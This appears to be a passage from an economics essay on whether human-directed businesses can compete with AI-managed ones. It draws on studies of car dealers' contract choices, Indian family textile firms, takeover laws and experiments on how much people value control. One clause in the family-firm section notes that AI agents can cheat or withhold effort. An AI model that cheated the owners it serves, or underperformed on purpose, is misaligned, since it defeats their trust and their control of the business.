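Checks that art is human-made are becoming more demanding. McLennan, in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist*, reports that some contests want artists to document their sources of inspiration, and that insurers ask for proof of human authorship before they cover productions. He adds that nobody could detect whether an AI had improved an idea before the artist started work. In the Bangladeshi survey, people recognised videos of the creative process more often than any other sign of human effort, though AI can generate videos too.

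Human direction is harder to prove than human labour. A video of a potter at the wheel is decent evidence that a person made the pot, but it does not show who decided to make pots, chose the design or set the price. The game experiment recorded every message the designers sent to the coding agent. Outside a laboratory, a person could ask one AI for ideas and paste its answer into another, and the record would look the same as if the ideas were their own. A label for human-directed companies would therefore face the problem of nominal control, because an inspector could not tell from a manager's signature who had made the decision.

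Customers also have to notice the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Some versions included a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants later had trouble remembering where the picture came from. A small mark on a tin of beans would probably get even less attention.

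### Human management of ordinary goods

The competitive argument covers businesses that sell art, but also those that sell beans, insurance and plumbing supplies. For these everyday products, the useful question is whether customers would pay more for the same product because a person owns or manages the company. None of the experiments described here tests that directly. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, reports that people were less inclined to buy food when a label said its picture came from AI, especially when the food was expensive. But the participants only stated their intentions, and they may have worried that the real food would look different from the picture. Customers would not have that reason to distrust a tin of beans if an AI had chosen the supplier.

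The price premium a company would need to justify keeping human managers depends heavily on its size. Suppose a shop with yearly sales of $500,000 would save $75,000 by replacing its manager with an AI that makes equally good decisions. The shop's customers would have to pay 15% more to make the human worth keeping. A retail chain with sales of $1 billion might spend $5 million a year on the people who make its main decisions, and would need a premium of only 0.5% to keep them. If the AI's decisions were also better and would raise profits by another $20 million, the chain would need a premium of 2.5%.

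A premium of half a percent could therefore matter a great deal to a large company, but the experiments so far are much too small to detect one. In the game experiment, the margin of error was about 6 cents on a price of about 37 cents, or 16%. Reducing it to half a percent would take around 1,000 times as many bids. A supermarket chain could record that many purchases. It could put up signs in randomly chosen branches saying that a person decides what the branch sells and what it charges, then compare sales with the other branches. The test would work only if people made those decisions in every branch, so that the signs were true and the goods were equally well chosen.

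## Owners shielded from competition: car dealers and family firms

An owner whose customers pay nothing extra for human direction may still be able to afford it if rivals can't easily take those customers away. Some American car dealers have few nearby competitors selling the same brand, and in 2011 a 50% tariff protected Indian textile firms from Chinese imports. Owners like these can make worse decisions than an AI would and stay in business. But protection from rivals does not make human direction more profitable than delegating to AI, and it can make people careless. Nearly all the evidence comes from firms run by people, so it shows more about how badly a protected firm can be managed and still survive than about how protected owners would use AI.

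### A choice between two bonus contracts

U.S. state franchise laws bar carmakers from selling directly to the public, so independent dealers sell the cars. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, studied 4,170 dealers of one large manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. Each year, dealers could choose one of two bonus contracts or neither. The high-bonus contract cost $40,000 a year and the low-bonus contract $20,000. Both paid a bonus on every vehicle sold in a month if the dealer's sales were at least 95% of those in the same month of the previous year.

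In 2017, a dealer who sold slightly more than the year before received $200 per vehicle under the high-bonus contract and $150 under the low-bonus contract. At those rates, a dealer with 50 sales a month would have earned $80,000 after the fee under the high-bonus contract and $70,000 under the low-bonus one. With 20 sales a month, the dealer would have earned $8,000 under the high-bonus contract and $16,000 under the low-bonus one. The best choice depended heavily on how many vehicles the dealer expected to sell. In 2018 and 2019 the choice was simpler, because the high-bonus contract had twice the fee and twice the bonuses. A dealer who expected to profit from the low-bonus contract could expect twice the profit from the high-bonus one, and a dealer who expected a loss should have chosen neither.

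About 60% of the dealers signed up in at least one year, making 6,855 yearly choices. In 20% of these, the dealer would have earned more from the other contract or from no contract. The mistakes cost $18,453 a year on average, and $58,138 in the costliest tenth of cases. The most common mistake was taking the low-bonus contract when the high-bonus one would have paid more.

Some of these dealers were just unlucky, since nobody knows next year's sales, and others may have accepted a lower expected payment to reduce their risk. But many choices made sense only if the dealer expected something very unlikely. The typical dealer who lost between $50,000 and $60,000 by taking the low-bonus contract would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27%, which happened less than 5% of the time.

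Dealers could afford these mistakes. Those who signed up earned an average of about $262,000 a year from the contracts after fees, and the average mistake cost about 7% of that. When the high-bonus contract would have paid at least $100,000 more, dealers rarely failed to choose it.

An AI manager would probably have prevented most of the mistakes, but so would a spreadsheet of the previous year's sales. A dealer could use either and still make every decision, so the $18,453 loss was mostly due to inattention rather than to having a human in charge.

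### How rivals changed dealers' choices

Dealers with more local competition made fewer mistakes, but still made many. In the most competitive quarter of cases, the mistake rate was 17% and the average mistake cost almost as much as elsewhere. Huffman and colleagues estimate that the rate would be 16% under perfect competition and 34% under monopoly. Few dealers are near either extreme, and the estimated difference ranges from 11 to 25 percentage points when competition is measured in other ways. The data cover only one manufacturer, so a dealer with no rival selling the same brand still had to compete with other brands.

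Competition could reduce mistakes by driving careless dealers out of business or by making the others more careful. During the three years, 461 dealers closed or left the market. Excluding them hardly changed the results, and dealers in competitive markets were not significantly more likely to leave. Individual dealers also tended to make better choices when local competition increased. Huffman and colleagues think this is most likely because rivals make dealers watch their figures more closely. But three years is a short time for poor management to ruin a dealer, so closures might matter more over decades.

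If these dealers are typical, owners respond to rivals faster than selection alone would suggest. In the growth-gap model, a small advantage takes generations to shift capital from one group of owners to another, but dealers changed their choices within three years. Dealers with strong competitors might therefore hand decisions to AI quickly if doing so clearly raised profits. But even dealers with strong competitors got about one choice in six wrong. Owners can evidently keep a habit for years if it costs them a small enough share of their profits, and insisting on making decisions themselves could be one such habit.

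### Indian firms that stayed in the family

Indian textile firms had more to gain from better management. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that did not get it. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2011 and included 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Bloom's 2011 policy brief, also titled *Does Management Matter?*, describes firms of about 300 employees that received a diagnosis and then four months of advice.

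The consultants promoted 38 practices that were standard in American factories, such as keeping track of stock, recording quality problems and linking pay to performance. The advised plants increased their use of these practices from about 25% to 63%. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information about the practices was the main reason the firms had not adopted them earlier.

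In a more competitive market, better-managed firms might have driven the others out. But the tariff and limits on foreign ownership kept foreign competitors away, and the best Indian firms had trouble growing. Bloom explains that the courts were so overloaded that an owner could hardly get a dishonest manager prosecuted for fraud. Owners therefore kept important decisions within the family, so a firm could grow only as large as the owner's close relatives, almost always men, could manage.

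Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2021), in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, built a model to estimate what this reluctance costs. An owner has a fixed amount of management time, T, to divide among the firm's n products. Without outside managers, total profit is proportional to:

T^σ × n^(1 − σ).

σ measures how much profit depends on management. Akcigit and colleagues set it at about 0.47 so that the model reproduces the gains in the Indian experiment. At that value, a family that expands from one product to four earns only about 2.1 times as much, because each product gets a quarter of the owner's attention. If every product got as much attention as the first one originally did, at no extra cost, the family would earn four times as much.

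Owners in the model can also hire outside managers. A unit of a manager's skill is worth α units of the owner's time. Akcigit and colleagues estimate α at 0.43 in the United States and 0.21 in India, so the same manager is about half as useful to an Indian firm. They infer α from the share of workers who are hired managers, 12.5% in American manufacturing and 1.65% in Indian, after allowing for other reasons why Indian firms stay small. Distrust, weak courts and older technology could all lower α, and the estimate does not separate their effects.

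Trust seems to matter. Indian firms are more likely to hire outside managers in states where more people say that most people can be trusted, and less likely to when the owner has a larger family. These are only correlations, but they fit the explanation that owners turn to relatives because they can't rely on strangers.

The model predicts that if Indian firms could use outside managers as well as American firms do, their average size would rise by about 4% and about 11% of the gap in income per person between the two countries would close. The reverse change would affect American firms more, reducing their average size by 14%, because far more of them have the potential to grow.

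Small family firms with no plans to expand benefit when delegation is difficult. They don't need outside managers, but the ambitious competitors who could replace them can't grow without hiring some. Distrust of outside managers therefore protects these family firms from competition even when no tariff or licence does.

AI could remove that protection. An owner who fears fraud might trust software that has no bank account and records every order, even though AI agents can also cheat or withhold effort. The owner could then expand without hiring strangers, and competitors who kept every decision in the family would face larger rivals. Owners who distrust human managers might even go straight from family management to full delegation, without first hiring professional managers as family-owned companies like Walmart and Lego did. If owners came to distrust AI as much as they distrust strangers,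 their firms would probably stay small and human-directed.

The experiment also gives family owners some hope of keeping control. The advised firms became much more productive by learning better methods, and an AI adviser could supply that kind of information cheaply. The families would then need to delegate only if they wanted to grow beyond what they could manage with the adviser's help.

### Managers who preferred a quiet life

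Protection can also change how hard people work at running a business. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, usually by making a buyer wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Managers of the protected companies had less reason to fear that a new owner would replace them. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they feel safe.

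A takeover law applies to companies registered in the state, wherever their factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by a company registered in California. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first company, but both factories faced the same local economy.

Protected companies raised factory workers' wages by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%. They also seem to have enlarged their head-office staff. The annual rate at which they closed old factories fell by about two percentage points from 9%, and the rate at which they opened new ones fell by about the same amount from 7%. The companies did not grow overall, and their productivity and return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the managers seemed to want to avoid difficult decisions and keep peace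 with their employees, not to build empires.

Competition seems to have prevented this. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2007) studied the same laws in almost 11,000 companies. Yearly profit fell by an average of 0.6% of a company's assets. The fall was only 0.1% of assets in the most competitive fifth of industries, compared with 1.5% in the least competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak.

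These estimates may be unreliable. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that a takeover law could protect a company a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the state's other laws, earlier court decisions and the company's own defences. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that protected them, so the laws were not always independent of the companies' circumstances.

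If the findings are right, sheltered managers could be especially willing to hand decisions to AI. Choosing which factory to close is unpleasant, and an AI could make the choice and be blamed for it. But they might be slow to dismiss people, since they raised wages and probably employed more office staff when they had the chance. A sheltered company could therefore keep its human employees long after its managers stop making important decisions.

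Family owners may behave differently. A dealer who owns the whole business bears all the profit lost by not working hard, whereas the chief executive of a large American company usually owns less than 5% of the shares. That gives the dealer a stronger reason to work hard, but also to delegate to the AI if it would earn more.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Some owners might refuse to delegate because they value being in charge. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) measured this preference in an experiment with pairs of people. One person, the principal, could make a decision or leave it to the other, the agent. The person who decided chose one of two projects and paid for effort, which raised the chance of success. The principal set the minimum effort the agent would have to make to be given the decision.

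At that level of effort, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option was in effect a lottery with known prizes and probabilities. Bartling and colleagues later asked the principals to value the two lotteries without mentioning who had made the decisions. On average, the principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control, so they had valued control itself enough to make up the difference.

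In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar preference in a quiz experiment. Participants could bet either on their own answer to a question or on a partner's. Given how likely they thought each answer was to be right, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

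Applied to a business, these figures suggest that an owner would accept only slightly slower growth to keep making the decisions. If a firm would earn 8% a year on its capital under full delegation, an owner willing to give up 8% to 15% of those earnings would accept a return of 6.8% to 7.4%. The owner would keep making the decisions if doing so lowered the return by about half a percentage point a year, but would delegate if it lowered the return by three points.

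Running a business for decades is very different from answering a quiz, so owners' actual preference for control could be much stronger or weaker. Bartling and colleagues found that people gave up more to keep control when the stakes were higher, which suggests that the preference would not disappear in a large firm. People also gave up more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, so owners might still want to decide even if the AI were loyal. But the agents in both experiments were people. Owners may mind less about leaving a decision to a machine, or may feel in charge if they choose the shop's colours and leave the rest to AI.

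### Why the better manager can still fall behind

An owner who accepts lower profits to stay in charge need not fall behind one who delegates decisions to AI, because growth also depends on how much each owner spends. As in Blume and Easley's model of traders, better decisions do not guarantee faster growth. Suppose one owner stays in charge, earns 6% a year on capital and spends 1% of capital, while another delegates, earns 8% and spends 4%. The first owner's capital grows by 5% a year and the second's by 4%. If both start with $1 million, after 30 years the first has $4.3 million and the second has $3.2 million.

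The advantage here comes from thrift, not from human direction. A delegating owner who also spent only 1% would grow by 7% a year and outgrow both of the others. Even a human-directed owner who spent nothing could not outgrow a delegating owner who spent less than 2%. Human-directed owners as a group would therefore keep their share of capital only if they spent less than delegating owners, and making their own decisions does not guarantee that they would.

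Some owners might spend less if they saw running the business as one of their pleasures. An owner who keeps control, earns 6% and spends 2% grows as fast as one who hands decisions to AI, earns 8% and spends 4%. The first owner in effect buys control with money the second spends on other things. An AI-run company with no owner to support would still outgrow both.

### How long a shelter can last

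A protected market can give a human-directed owner much more time. In the table, protection adds four percentage points to an owner's yearly return on capital, and full delegation adds two:

| | Protected market | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| Human-directed owner | 10% | 6% |
| Fully delegating owner | 12% | 8% |

The protected human-directed owner earns more than a delegating owner in the open market, but would still earn two points more by delegating.

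The owner's share of all capital would also shrink eventually, because a dealer cannot keep investing in the same protected territory. Suppose the protected business has $10 million of capital and the owner puts all its profits into other human-directed businesses that earn 6%. A delegating owner who starts with $10 million in the open market and reinvests everything at 8% catches up after about 20 years. In this example, protection delays selection by roughly a generation, and the original business can carry on after that.

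Offers to buy the business could end human direction sooner. The protected business earns $1 million a year under its present owner and would earn $1.2 million under AI. A buyer who planned to delegate could offer up to 20% more than the business was worth to someone who planned to run it personally. An owner who valued control as much as the average principal in Bartling and colleagues' experiment would refuse an extra 16% but accept an extra 20%. Heirs who never enjoyed running the business might accept a much smaller premium. Nobody can force a family to sell, but a listed company without strong takeover defences lacks that protection.

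A shelter can also weaken as AI-run competitors improve, even if the law stays the same. Suppose an Indian family firm makes a roll of cloth for $120 and a foreign factory makes it for $100. With a 50% tariff, the foreign cloth costs at least $150 in India, so the family is safe. If AI management cuts the foreign factory's cost to $75, its cloth can sell for $112.50, and the family has to cut its own costs or close. A franchise law stops a manufacturer from selling cars directly, but it doesn't protect a dealer from other dealers, who could let AI make all their decisions and offer lower prices.

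Governments can remove the protection. If AI could answer buyers' questions, arrange loans and set prices, carmakers would gain more from selling without dealers, so they would have more reason to lobby against franchise laws. Dealers would lobby to keep them. The history of takeover laws suggests that a determined company can have a lot of influence. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's takeover law. But a dealer who has handed every decision to AI would have as much reason to defend the franchise laws as one who still runs the business, and would have more profit to spend on lobbying.
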